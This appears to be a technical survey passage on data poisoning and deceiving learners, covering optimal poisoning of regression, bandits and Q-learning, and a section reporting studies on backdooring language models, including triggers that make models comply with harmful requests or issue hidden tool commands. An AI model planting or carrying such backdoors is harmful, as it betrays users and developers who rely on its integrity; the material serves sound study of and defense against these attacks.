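The attacker chooses the data, training turns the data into a model, and she cares about what the model does. Let D be a dataset she can produce within her budget B, θ̂(D) the model that training produces from it, and C(θ) a cost that is low when model θ serves her. Optimal poisoning is then

$$\min_{D\in\mathcal D_B} C\big(\hat\theta(D)\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \hat\theta(D)=\arg\min_\theta\sum_{z\in D}\ell(\theta,z).$$

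The loss ℓ(θ, z) measures how badly the model fits the data point z. The learner's minimization is nested inside the attacker's, which makes this a *bilevel* problem. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) notes that poisoning is harder to work out than the more familiar attack of altering an input to a trained model, because poisoning involves the learning algorithm. An attacker who tested datasets one by one would have to retrain the model for each.

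If the loss is convex and has a single minimum, she can avoid this by replacing the inner minimization with an equation, because the trained model is then the only point where the gradient of the total loss is zero. *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015) applies this method to linear regression, logistic regression and support vector machines. Support vector machines need more general optimality conditions because their training problem has constraints.

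Suppose a learner fits a line y = wx by least squares to four points with x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and y = x. The optimality condition is

$$\sum_i x_i\,(y_i-wx_i)=0,$$

which gives a slope of w = 30/30 = 1. An attacker who wants a slope of 0.5 and can change only the y values needs changes d_i for which the sum of x_i d_i is −15. The changes with the smallest sum of squares are −0.5, −1, −1.5 and −2. They put every point exactly on the new line, so the fit looks perfect. If she may alter only one point, she should lower the one at x = 4 by 3.75, since the point at x = 1 would have to move by 15.

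The problem gets harder if the attacker can change the x values too. The equation then multiplies her unknowns together, so the one-level problem is no longer convex. A search can stop at a dataset that no small change improves, even though a very different one would do more harm. *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods* (2021) studies attacks on controllers built from measurements of a machine, where the same difficulty arises. The paper's algorithm guarantees only a local optimum, but small changes to the data still made some of the controlled systems unstable.

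For deep networks, even the step from two levels to one fails, because a network has many parameter settings with zero gradient, and the one that training reaches depends on the starting point, the order of the data and when training stops. Calculating how the trained model responds to a changed data point would also require solving a system with one equation per parameter, and there may be billions of parameters. Researchers therefore use approximations, such as following the effect of a data point through a limited number of training steps. The damage from any attack found this way is only a lower bound on the worst case. The survey *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019) describes the general problem of finding the best training set as open.

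### The update rule sets the price

How many false inputs an attacker needs depends on how the learner weighs new data against old. Suppose she wants to raise a learner's estimate from 0 to 0.5, and no input can be larger than 1. If the learner keeps a running average with a step of 0.1, the estimate after n false inputs is

$$1-0.9^n,$$

which is 0.47 after six and 0.52 after seven. Seven are enough however long the learner has been running. A plain mean that has already seen 100 zeros reaches n/(100 + n), so she needs 100 false inputs, and after 1,000 zeros she would need 1,000.

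The running average also recovers faster. Seven honest zeros bring it back down to 0.25, whereas the plain mean needs 200 of them.

The best time to falsify inputs also depends on which estimates benefit the attacker. Suppose she can falsify seven of the running average's next 100 inputs. If only the final estimate counts, she should falsify the last seven, which gives a final estimate of 0.52. Falsifying the first seven would leave less than 0.0001 by the end. If she gains from the estimate in every round, the first seven are better. They add a total of about 7 to the estimates over the 100 rounds, while the last seven add only 2.3 because the game ends before they have their full effect.

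Wang and Chaudhuri found a similar pattern with real classifiers in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*. Their learner updates a linear classifier by gradient descent on a stream of 400 examples, and their attacker knows the whole stream in advance. Changing one example affects every later model, so Wang and Chaudhuri trace its influence forwards step by step. Mei and Zhu's method doesn't apply, because a model in the middle of a stream doesn't minimize any total loss.

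With a constant or slowly shrinking step size, Wang and Chaudhuri's attacks concentrated on the end of the stream when only the final classifier mattered, and mostly shifted towards the beginning when every intermediate classifier counted. With a rapidly shrinking step size, the attacks targeted early examples in both cases, and these learners were the most vulnerable. Wang and Chaudhuri suspect that such a classifier relies heavily on a few early examples. A running average can do the same. With a step of 0.25/t in round t, the first of 100 inputs counts more than 30 times as much as the last, whereas a step of 1/t gives the plain mean, which weights all inputs equally.

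### When planning ahead pays

Poisoning a data stream is an optimal control problem. Experiments by Zhang and colleagues show that an attacker who considers only the present can do much worse than one who plans ahead.

In the simplest experiment, numbers arrive from two overlapping groups centred on −1 and 1, and a clustering program tries to locate the centres. The attacker wants it to settle on −3 and 3. She pays for altering each number and for each round in which the program's centres are far from her targets. Over 500 rounds, the total discounted costs were:

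| Attacker | Cost |
|---|---|
| Makes no changes | 3,643 |
| Greedy, minimizes the cost of the current round | 3,372 |
| Plans 100 rounds ahead | 1,265 |
| Knows all future data | 1,256 |

The greedy attacker alters each number only slightly, because one number barely moves the centres and a large alteration would lose more than it gained within the round. The planner accepts that early loss for a larger gain later. She makes large changes at first, then needs only small ones to hold the centres in place.

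A simplified version shows what makes greed so costly here. Let the learner keep a running average with step η, and let the honest data always equal the same number. Each round, the attacker pays the square of her alteration plus λ times the squared distance between the updated average and her target, and she discounts each later round by γ. A one-unit alteration moves the average by η immediately, by η(1 − η) a round later, and so on. In the long run, she moves the average a fraction

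$$\frac{\kappa}{1+\kappa},\qquad \kappa=\frac{\lambda\eta}{1-\gamma(1-\eta)}$$

of the way from the honest data to her target. A greedy attacker ignores the future, which amounts to setting γ to zero. With λ = 10, and γ = 0.99 for the planner, the results are:

| Learner's step η | Greedy attacker | Planning attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 91% |
| 1 | 91% | 91% |

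Choosing alterations greedily works almost as well as planning ahead when the learner forgets quickly, because most of an alteration's effect then comes at once. It also works well when λ is so large that even a slight movement justifies a big alteration. If alterations carry no penalty up to a fixed limit, as in the running-average example with seven false inputs, the greedy plan pushes every input to the limit, which is also the best plan. The first row uses the step size and weights from the clustering experiment, where the program learned slowly.

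Zhang and colleagues then tried ten tasks with real data, five clustering and five classification. Greedy attacks did only slightly better than no attack on all ten. Planning 80 rounds ahead was feasible in the time available on seven tasks, and there it matched an attacker who knew the future. On the other three, the planner could look only 20 rounds ahead and behaved like a mixture of the greedy attacker and the one who knew the future. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning did better on those three, because it learned its policy before the attack instead of planning again in every round. The learners were all small, with at most 30 input features.

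In a defender's test, a greedy attack that achieves little is therefore weak evidence of safety, especially if the learner changes slowly.

### Steering a bandit learner

Websites select news articles and advertisements with bandit learners, which see only the reward from the option they choose. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) studies an attacker who sees each choice and reward, and can change the reward before it reaches the learner. She picks a target option that isn't the best one, and wants the learner to choose it so often that the share of rounds in which it chooses anything else shrinks toward zero. She also wants to keep the total amount by which she changes the rewards small.

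Suppose at first that the attacker knows each option's average reward, and that option i's average exceeds the target's by Δ_i. Whenever the learner chooses a non-target option, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to make that option's average at least ε below the target's. She never changes the target's rewards.

The learner now faces an altered problem in which the target really does look best. If it chooses other options N times, its regret in the altered problem is at least εN. Many bandit algorithms guarantee an expected regret of at most c ln T, for some constant c, so on average

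$$N\le\frac{c\ln T}{\varepsilon},\qquad \text{cost}\le(\Delta_{\max}+\varepsilon)\,\frac{c\ln T}{\varepsilon}.$$

The attacker's cost therefore grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, T. Increasing T from 10,000 to a million raises ln T from 9.2 to 13.8, so the upper bound on her cost rises only 1.5 times when the game is 100 times as long.

The attack requires little tampering because a good bandit algorithm soon stops trying options that look bad, and the attacker lowers a reward only when the algorithm tries one of them. If she raised the target's rewards instead, she would have to tamper in almost every round, and the total change to the rewards would grow in proportion to T.

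In practice the attacker doesn't know the averages. Lowering the rewards of all the other options by the same fixed amount works only if that amount exceeds the largest gap Δ_i, which is also unknown. Jun and colleagues solve this by estimating the averages from the rewards the attacker has seen and adding a margin for error. They prove that, against two common algorithms, the total change to the rewards grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. One of these is *UCB* (upper confidence bound), which chooses the option whose average could plausibly be the highest. With two options, noise of standard deviation 1 and a gap of 1, their formula gives a million-round attack in which UCB chooses the better option at most about 126 times. With 95 per cent probability, the attacker changes the rewards by less than 500 in total, or 0.0005 a round.

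The other algorithm, *ε-greedy*, usually chooses the option with the best average reward so far, but sometimes chooses at random. The attacker can't prevent the random choices, and she has to falsify the reward whenever one misses the target. If the probability of a random choice in round t falls like 1/t, the expected number of them over T rounds grows like ln T, and so does the total amount by which she has to change the rewards. If the learner kept exploring in, say, 5 per cent of rounds, that total would grow in proportion to T, but the learner would also waste a share of its rounds when nobody was attacking it.

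An attacker can sometimes change the rewards less in total by making each change larger. In the UCB example, increasing her extra margin from 1 to 3 reduces the limit on non-target choices from 126 to about 16. Jun and colleagues found that if she knows T in advance, a suitable margin reduces the total change to roughly the square root of ln T. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020) gives an attack that needs a total change of this order and proves the first lower bound on the total any attacker needs, which shows that the attack is close to optimal.

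An attacker can also steer UCB without falsifying rewards. In Liu and Lai (2020), *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits*, the attacker changes which option the system carries out, and the learner credits the reward to the option it chose. As with falsified rewards, the total manipulation grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

### Linear bandits that resist

The argument for ordinary bandits assumes that the attacker can make one option look bad without affecting what the learner believes about another. In a *linear bandit*, each option has a list of known features x and an average reward of x·θ, where θ is an unknown list of weights. All the options share these weights, so evidence about one option is also evidence about the others.

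Suppose a shop sells one-kilogram and two-kilogram bags of the same rice, and the learner knows that profit is proportional to weight. The true profit is 0.5 per kilogram. An attacker wants the learner to prefer the small bag. If she succeeds, the learner will sell small bags in nearly every round, and she can't falsify most of those profits without her total falsification growing in proportion to the number of rounds, T. The learner therefore sees that a kilogram earns 0.5, concludes that the large bag earns 1, and goes back to selling it. She can falsify the large bag's profits each time this happens, but the unfalsified small-bag sales that follow will lead the learner back to the large bag.

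To succeed while keeping the total change to the rewards growing more slowly than the number of rounds T, the attacker needs false weights that agree with the true ones about the target's reward but make every other option look worse. Such weights may exist when there are several features. For example, if one product depends only on the first feature and another only on the second, she can change the second weight without contradicting the first product's rewards. *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (2021) proves that whether an attack is possible depends on whether a convex quadratic program has a solution, which a computer can check quickly. A defender who knows the features and true weights can therefore find out whether an environment is attackable without simulating any attack, and some environments are provably unattackable in this sense.

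### Falsified costs in Q-learning

A bandit learner's choice doesn't affect which situation it faces next. *Q-learning* handles problems where it does. The learner estimates a number Q(i, a) for every state i and action a, the total cost it can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. These numbers satisfy

$$Q(i,a)=c(i,a)+\beta\,\mathbb E_j\big[\min_b Q(j,b)\big],$$

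where c is the immediate cost, E_j is the average over the states j that action a may lead to, and β, which is less than 1, discounts the future.

*Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals* (Huang and Zhu, 2019) studies an attacker who replaces the true costs c with false costs c̃. If the false costs are bounded and always the same for a given state and action, the learner still converges, but to the correct Q-values for c̃ instead of c.

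Small lies can change those values only so much. Let d be the largest change to any cost and e the largest resulting change to any Q-value. A Q-value can change by at most d through its own cost and by at most βe through the values of later states. Therefore e ≤ d + βe, or

$$e\le\frac{d}{1-\beta}.$$

Let D be the smallest change in Q-values that could make the attacker's preferred policy look best. If every change she makes to a cost is smaller than (1 − β)D, the learner can't adopt that policy.

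Huang and Zhu's example is a hydroelectric reservoir with three water levels and a valve that is either open or shut. Given the true costs, the learner opens the valve at the high and middle levels and shuts it at the low level to save water. The attacker wants the valve shut at the high level, which would make the reservoir overflow. In this example, D is 17.66 and β is 0.8, so the attack fails if every false cost is within 3.53 of the true one.

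That guarantee is cautious. Huang and Zhu also prove an exact condition. Let V†(i) be the long-run cost, at the false prices, of following the attacker's policy from state i. The learner adopts that policy if and only if

$$V^\dagger(i)<\tilde c(i,a)+\beta\,\mathbb E_j\big[V^\dagger(j)\big]$$

for every state i and every action a that her policy doesn't choose there. In words, no single departure from her policy may look worthwhile. In the reservoir, this means she has to change at least one cost by more than 17.66, five times the guaranteed limit. The simple bound is weaker because it ignores the fact that higher costs later on make both valve positions look worse. If she can change only the cost of keeping the valve shut at the high level, she has to lower it by more than 35.

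The exact condition also makes the best attack easy to compute when the attacker knows the whole environment. For a fixed target policy, every V† is a weighted sum of the false costs, so the condition is a set of linear inequalities, and finding the false costs with the smallest squared change is a convex problem. If the attacker instead wants to change as few costs as possible, the problem becomes combinatorial.

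An attacker may not need access to the state where she wants to change the learner's action. In their reservoir example, Huang and Zhu show that she can make the learner open the valve at the low water level by falsifying costs only at the high level, whatever the true costs at the low level. The falsified cost of a high level is so large that the learner drains the reservoir to avoid it. A defender who checks only the costs at the low level would find nothing wrong.

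### Poisoning language models

Nobody can compute the optimal poisoning of a large language model, so the evidence comes from experiments with particular attacks. Developers first *pretrain* a model to predict text, using a very large collection that comes largely from the public web. They then *fine-tune* it on a smaller set of examples so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. An attacker may be able to place text in either set. Most studies test backdoors that activate when the prompt contains a particular trigger.

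Earlier researchers assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the pretraining data, such as 0.1 per cent. This made large models look safer, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to poison more of it. A model with 13 billion parameters might train on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Poisoning 0.1 per cent of them would take about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

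Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by pretraining 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The rest, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, trained on half or twice that amount. Each model's data contained 100, 250 or 500 randomly placed poisoned documents, meant to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers ran every combination with three random seeds.

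The attack worked with 250 documents at every model size and failed with 100. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity, a measure of how hard text is to predict, by more than 50. The successful attacks raised it by more than 200. The 250 documents had about the same effect on the largest and smallest models, although they made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training tokens and 0.0035 per cent of the smallest's, a share over 20 times as large.

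The larger clean datasets didn't dilute the poison, as they would have if the model behaved like a plain mean of its training data. One likely reason is that the trigger hardly ever appears in clean text. A simple learner that counts how often gibberish follows each phrase would base its prediction after the trigger only on the documents that contain the trigger, however many others it had read. When a spam filter is poisoned with ordinary words, clean data does counteract the poison, because legitimate mail contains the same words. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset some dilution.

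They also resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model, this time with a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than the share. Putting many poisoned examples in the same training step made the attack less efficient. The researchers suspect that a model needs some number of separate updates to learn the behaviour, and leave this for further study. Continued training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed in.

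In fine-tuning, the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success, and the model still behaved normally without the trigger.

Souly and colleagues reproduced this attack from earlier work because they could measure its effect during pretraining, and they didn't search for the most effective documents. An attacker who did might need fewer than 250, and might succeed with 100 even though 100 failed in this study. They cite a 2025 study by Bouaziz and colleagues in which optimized poisoned text teaches a model a response to a prompt that never appears in its training data.

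The experiments also leave out much that would matter in practice. Producing gibberish is easy to learn and not very dangerous. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, and nobody tested whether the pretraining backdoors would survive the fine-tuning that developers normally do before release.

Later fine-tuning studies support the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but the number needed varies widely. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports that a backdoor that made models comply with requests stopped getting more effective at around 50 poisoned examples, largely regardless of model size or the amount of clean data. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), which covers small add-ons to existing models, a backdoor needed at least 23 poisoned examples to work reliably in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and at most 15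 in a 7-billion-parameter one. The larger model was no safer, though two models aren't enough to establish a trend.

*SilentCall* (2026) found a much higher threshold for a backdoor that makes an AI agent issue a hidden command to one of its software tools. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a working backdoor, and success became common from about 1,000. Using 750 examples did not work reliably even when they made up 49 per cent of the data. The poisoned share still affects how easily a defender can find the backdoor, because the clean examples teach the model to behave normally when the trigger is absent. With too few clean examples, the model misbehaves without the trigger, and ordinary testing can expose the backdoor.

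Poisoning can work without a trigger. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines comments in public discussions that favour one of two competing entities. When these comments made up 0.1 per cent of the tokens, a model with 65 million parameters preferred the favoured entity 73.9 per cent of the time, up from 55.3 per cent. At 0.001 per cent, the increase was only 3 percentage points. Fine-tuning removed more of the effect in larger models. About 40 per cent of the effect remained in the smallest model, but less than 15 per cent remained in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

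*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures how much gibberish and text that switches languages in the training data worsen a model's overall predictions on clean text. The model's sensitivity depended on its size and on how far training had progressed, so a figure from one point in training may not hold at another.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tracks pretraining backdoors through fine-tuning, training on human preferences and reinforcement learning in models with up to 4 billion parameters. Its runs with less than 0.1 per cent poisoned data use a single random seed each, so it is hard to separate the effect of the poison from chance.

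## When the update rule is only partly known

Few deceivers know the learner's exact rule. They may know only its general form, have a list of possible rules, or have a model fitted to the learner's past behaviour. How much worse they do without the exact rule depends on the game.

In Overman's game of training and harvesting, the best time to switch depends on ηT, the learning rate multiplied by the length of the game, but a wrong estimate of ηT reduces her earnings only a little. The table shows her earnings, as a share of T, for different combinations of the ηT she plans for and the true ηT.

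| True ηT | Plans for 4 | Plans for 40 | Plans for 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| 40 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| 400 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

If she plans for 40, she earns at least about 93 per cent of the best possible total in every row, even though the fastest learner is a hundred times as fast as the slowest. Training for too long wastes only the extra time, but stopping too early may leave the learner half-trained for the rest of the game.

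In the logic game used in the hardness proof, the learner plays Done only because Done leads by a single point, so a deceiver who is slightly wrong about the learner's payoffs could lose the whole prize.

### Trying a list of candidate rules

Suppose the deceiver has a list F of candidate rules, one of which is correct. The pool shark, for example, might think the stranger remembers two rounds and is one of three types. A trusting stranger bets if she played badly in at least one of them, a wary one bets only if she played badly in both, and a proud one bets only if she played well in both, because he wants to beat a strong player. As before, she earns 5 for playing well when he has bet, 1 for playing well when he hasn't, and nothing for playing badly. The table gives her average payoff per round.

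| Stranger | Repeats badly, badly, well, well | Always plays well | Best possible plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 2.5 | 1 | 3.33 |
| Wary | 1.5 | 1 | 1.67 |
| Proud | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |

If the stranger's rule involves no chance, she can identify it quickly. She plays badly twice, and if he then stays out, he is proud. If he bets, she plays well, and he is trusting if he bets again and wary if he doesn't. In the general method described by Ahmadi and colleagues, the deceiver plays m actions to which at least two of the remaining candidates would respond differently, eliminates those inconsistent with the learner's response, and repeats until one remains. This takes O(m|F|) rounds, where m is the learner's memory and |F| is the number of candidates. She can then compute the best plan against the remaining rule.

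Ruling out candidate update rules takes much longer if the learner randomizes, because a single response no longer eliminates any of them. The deceiver needs to see about 270 decisions to tell whether the learner bets with probability 0.5 or 0.6, with a 5 per cent chance of error either way.

Ahmadi and colleagues' method works without identifying the learner's rule. For each candidate rule, they compute the sequence of 2m actions that earns the most in its second half, as in their half-payoff algorithm for long memories. The deceiver treats these sequences as the options of a bandit problem. She plays one from start to finish, records what its second half earned, and uses a standard bandit algorithm to choose the next. The first half of each sequence replaces everything the learner remembers, so earlier trials don't affect what the second half earns.

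The game has room for about T/(2m) trials, each worth at most m points if payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The bandit algorithm they use has regret proportional to the square root of the number of options times the number of trials. Multiplying by m to convert this back into points gives

$$m\cdot O\!\left(\sqrt{|F|\,\frac{T}{2m}}\right)=O\!\left(\sqrt{|F|\,mT}\right).$$

The correct rule's own sequence is one of the options, and repeating it earns at least about half of OPT, the best possible total against that rule. The deceiver's expected total is therefore at least

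$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{OPT}-O\!\left(\sqrt{|F|\,mT}+m\right).$$

If the game becomes 100 times as long, the regret term becomes only 10 times as large. For large T, she is therefore guaranteed close to half of what she could have earned if she had known the rule from the start.

The guarantee requires every candidate to be count-based with the same memory m. Ahmadi and colleagues also assume a "blank" action that always gives both players zero. Playing it m times clears the learner's memory. The bound hardly depends on this action. Without it, only the first m rounds could earn the shark more than she can repeat later. That would lose her at most another m/2 points, which the bound's last term already covers. But the blank action ensures that she can recreate any profitable opening, so OPT grows in proportion to T whenever it isn't zero.

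If the correct rule isn't on the list, the deceiver still earns almost as much as the best sequence she tried, but that may be very little. A shark who considered only trusting and wary strangers would earn 0.5 a round from a proud one, when she could have earned 5. She can guard against this by adding options that aren't tied to any candidate, such as always playing well. Each addition increases the regret term slightly.

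The method also fails if the learner never forgets, because each trial then changes the results of later ones. In Ahmadi and colleagues' game with the prime numbers, a deceiver who plays Done too early permanently loses the prize. A deceiver who uses a bandit algorithm is also a learner, so anyone who can falsify her rewards can mislead her.

### Unknown payoffs

If the deceiver doesn't know the learner's payoffs, the list of candidate rules becomes unmanageable, since every payoff table produces a different rule. In *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) asked whether she can find out the payoffs during the game if she knows only that the learner is no-regret. They measured her success against the Stackelberg value, which she could secure by honest play if she knew the payoffs.

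If she doesn't know the learner's payoffs, she can't always guarantee herself the Stackelberg value. The paper describes two games in which she has the same payoffs but the learner has different ones. Whatever plan she uses, some no-regret learner keeps her below the Stackelberg value by a fixed amount per round in one of the two games. A no-regret guarantee allows the learner some mistakes, and it can use them to hide its payoffs.

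An estimate of the payoffs is enough if she leaves a margin for error. In the pool hall, for instance, the stranger should bet if slightly more than half of the shark's rounds are bad. At exactly half he may do either, so she aims for a margin d above that. The margin costs her about dT over the game. Each time the stranger responds wrongly, he loses an amount proportional to d, so if his total regret is at most f(T), he can do this only about f(T)/d times. Her total loss is therefore roughly

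$$dT+\frac{f(T)}{d},$$

which is smallest when d is √(f(T)/T). It then grows like √(T f(T)), and Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar prove that this rate is essentially the best possible. If f(T) is √T, she loses on the order of 1,000 points over 10,000 rounds and a million over 100 million, so the loss per round falls from about 0.1 to 0.01.

To get such an estimate, she needs to know something about how the learner updates. If it uses multiplicative weights, its probabilities reveal a lot about its payoffs. In the guessing game with a learning rate of 1, after she hides the coin on the right once, the learner guesses left with probability 9 per cent, guesses right with probability 66 per cent and sits out with probability 25 per cent. The logarithm of 66/9 is about 2, which is how much more guessing right earned than guessing left. The logarithm of 66/25 is about 1, the advantage of guessing right over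 sitting out. If she can see the probabilities, she needs only one round with each of her actions to learn every payoff difference that matters to the learner's behaviour.

Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar prove a similar result for a broader family of rules whose step sizes the deceiver knows, even if the learner adds random noise to hide its payoffs. The deceiver averages out the noise by repeating each action. If she explores for the best length of time, her losses from exploring and from the remaining errors grow like T^(2/3). This is less than the T^(3/4) she loses anyway when f(T) is √T, so the noise barely protects the learner.

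Another method, for games with two actions per player, doesn't require knowing the exact rule. It assumes only that the learner always shifts towards whichever action would have done better in the last round. The deceiver plays a mixed strategy, sees which way the learner moves, and halves the range that could contain the point where the learner's preference switches. Ten tests locate that point to within about a thousandth.

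A deceiver who uses these methods secures the Stackelberg value, which means a deception bonus of zero. The methods are still useful to her, because once she knows the payoffs and the rule, she can plan a deception as before.

*Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) studies the reverse case, in which the optimizer knows the learner's rule exactly but the learner is unsure of the optimizer's payoffs. The learner knows only that the optimizer has one of k possible sets of payoffs, and how likely each is. It must choose a rule and reveal it before the game starts. In effect, the rule offers a menu of average outcomes, and each type of optimizer steers the learner to the one it prefers.

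A learner that insists on a no-regret rule can find the best one in polynomial time. The learner assigns an outcome to each optimizer type and switches to a rule with low swap regret if the optimizer departs from all of those outcomes. Without the no-regret condition, the problem is still manageable when there are few types or the game is small, but a central step becomes NP-hard when there are many types and the game is large. A known rule can therefore still be a good one if its designer has planned for an opponent who knows it. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues add that in some games multiplicative weights is never the best choice, whatever the learner believes about its opponent.

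### When the algorithm hardly matters

A deceiver doesn't need to know the learner's algorithm if she only has to give it consistent false answers. For example, a follower can mislead a leader by inventing payoffs and responding to every strategy the leader tries as though they were real. Any algorithm that learns correctly from those responses will reach the same conclusion.

Birmpas and colleagues work out exactly which outcomes he can bring about. Let M be the leader's *maximin* payoff, the most she can guarantee herself without knowing anything about him. Suppose he wants her to play the mixed strategy x while he plays action j. He behaves as though j were his best reply to x, and answers every other strategy with whatever hurts her most. She will settle on x if it earns her at least M, because her other strategies seem to earn no more than that. If it earns her less than M, she can do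 better with her maximin strategy. For each action j, his problem is therefore

$$\max_x\;u_F(x,j)\quad\text{where}\quad u_L(x,j)\ge M,$$

where u_F is his true payoff and u_L is hers. This is a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly, and he needs only one for each of his actions. Birmpas and colleagues also show that he can nearly always back up this behaviour with an ordinary payoff table, and can make the leader's choice unique at an arbitrarily small cost to himself.

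In the two-by-two example, the leader's maximin payoff is zero, because the follower can always choose his safe option. She would earn 0.9 if she knew his true payoffs, but by behaving as though the safe option were worth almost 1 to him, he can push her payoff towards zero and his own towards 1. Learning about him may therefore earn her no more than she could have had without learning anything.

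The deceiver still needs to know the learner's payoffs, and he has to keep up the pretense for as long as she is learning. He also needs her to learn accurately, because the best lie often leaves her close to a point where her choice would change.

A deceiver can allow for errors in the learner's estimate by choosing the lie that does best in the worst case. Suppose an attacker can rob one of two shops, which hold goods worth 3 and 1. A defender with one guard wants to lose as little as possible, and decides how often to post him at the first shop rather than the second. A robbery succeeds only if the shop is unguarded. If the attacker always chooses the better target, the defender guards the first shop 75 per cent of the time and loses 0.75 on average.

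Now suppose she uses his past attacks to estimate how carefully he chooses targets. She uses *quantal response*, a standard model in which the probability of attacking target i is proportional to e^{λU_i}, where U_i is his expected gain there. If λ is zero, he chooses at random, and the higher λ is, the more carefully he chooses. For any λ from zero to about 0.5, her best defence under this model is always to guard the first shop. If he knows that her estimate can be off by up to 0.25, he imitates a λ of 0.25, which keeps her estimate between zero and 0.5. She then always guards the first shop, and once she has settled on this, he robs the second and gains 1.

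If the defender's estimate of λ could be off by as much as 1, the attacker would do best to imitate a λ of zero. In the worst case she would estimate 1 and guard the first shop 88 per cent of the time, and he would still gain 0.88. But he gains only if he can stop imitating after she has committed. If he had to keep attacking at random, he would get 0.5, less than he would get by being honest. The defender can avoid being deceived by ignoring his record and guarding the first shop 75 per cent of the time, which is her maximin strategy.

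### Learners that adapt between encounters

A learner may also update itself after each encounter ends. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, simulated a traveller who tries to hide its destination from such an observer, as the driver of a cash truck might. The traveller crossed a grid of 49 × 49 or 100 × 100 squares with large obstacles and five possible destinations. The observer, a neural network already trained on honest routes, received the first 40 to 60 per cent of each route and assigned a probability to each destination. It then received the whole route and the true destination, and updated itself. The traveller learned what the observer had predicted. Each experiment used 100 random seeds, with 400 trips per run.

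If the traveller only adjusts its route after each trip to exploit the observer's latest prediction, its adjustments are always out of date, because the observer updates too. *Deceptive Meta Planning*, the method Cao and colleagues propose, also changes the policy from which the traveller starts adapting. It does this after every two trips, so that the next few adjustments will leave the traveller better able to deceive the updated observer.

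Deceptive Meta Planning kept the observer's probability for the true destination lower than any of the four alternatives did throughout the 400 trips, though its routes were slightly longer. Two earlier deceptive planners, which assume that the observer doesn't learn, became steadily less effective, as did the traveller that only adjusted after each trip. In a further test, pirates chased the traveller towards whichever destination the observer thought most likely. The researchers ran 100 trials with travellers and observers taken from trips 50, 200 and 400. The pirates caught every kind of traveller more often as the observer gained experience, but they caught the one using Deceptive Meta Planning least often.

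Cao and colleagues attribute the advantage to anticipating how the observer will learn. Their explanation is supported by the fact that performance fell to about the level of the simpler method when the second adjustment came after every trip instead of every two. But the successful traveller also used a much wider variety of routes, and none of the alternatives chose at random among several good routes, so the experiment can't show whether the advantage came from anticipation or variety. The traveller also received the observer's exact probabilities after each trip, which a real enemy is unlikely to provide.

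Language-model agents can adapt within a conversation by using its earlier content, without any change to their parameters. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) describes the first experiments on *opponent shaping* with such agents, in which one agent tries to influence how another learns. The shaping agent used ShapeLLM, an algorithm that doesn't require a model of the other agent's update rule. In simple repeated games, the agents could influence each other's learning through play alone. This makes language-model agents plausible targets for deception. But shaping can also lead both players to a better outcome, so influence alone doesn't establish a deception bonus.

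### Does the deceiver need a model?

Suppose the pool shark meets the same stranger every week. If she relies on a simple trick, such as missing easy shots before the stakes go up, he will see through it after a few losses. If she relies on an intuition too subtle for him to work out, he can still notice that he keeps losing and change how he decides, perhaps by asking other players about her. Her intuition then fails, and she has to build a new one. But if she has a working model of him, she can give it his experiences, predict when he will become suspicious, and change her tactics first. So it seems that only a deceiver who runs a model of the learner can keep deceiving it.

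A trick can stop working when the learner adapts, as the two older planners did in Cao and colleagues' experiment. But the argument assumes that the learner will eventually respond to the trick itself. A stranger who remembers only one round never does, so the shark can alternate bad and good rounds forever without thinking about him.

A deceiver may not need to keep a model of the learner even when the learner is more capable. Braverman and colleagues' seller follows a schedule, fixed in advance, that exploits how mean-based buyers respond to losses. Designing the schedule required understanding how such buyers learn, but the seller never has to simulate her particular buyer.

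Feedback can also take the place of a model of the opponent. In *L2E*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) trained a program against many different opponents so that it could adapt to a new one after a few interactions, without an explicit model of how that opponent played. It quickly adapted to unfamiliar opponents with diverse styles in two poker games and a simple soccer game. This is weaker evidence than Braverman and colleagues' result, because the opponents may not have been learning. In Dürsch and colleagues' Cournot experiment, the opponents were learning programs, and people exploited most of them without knowing their rules. Some of those people may have formed a mental model of the program, so the experiment doesn't show whether they needed one.

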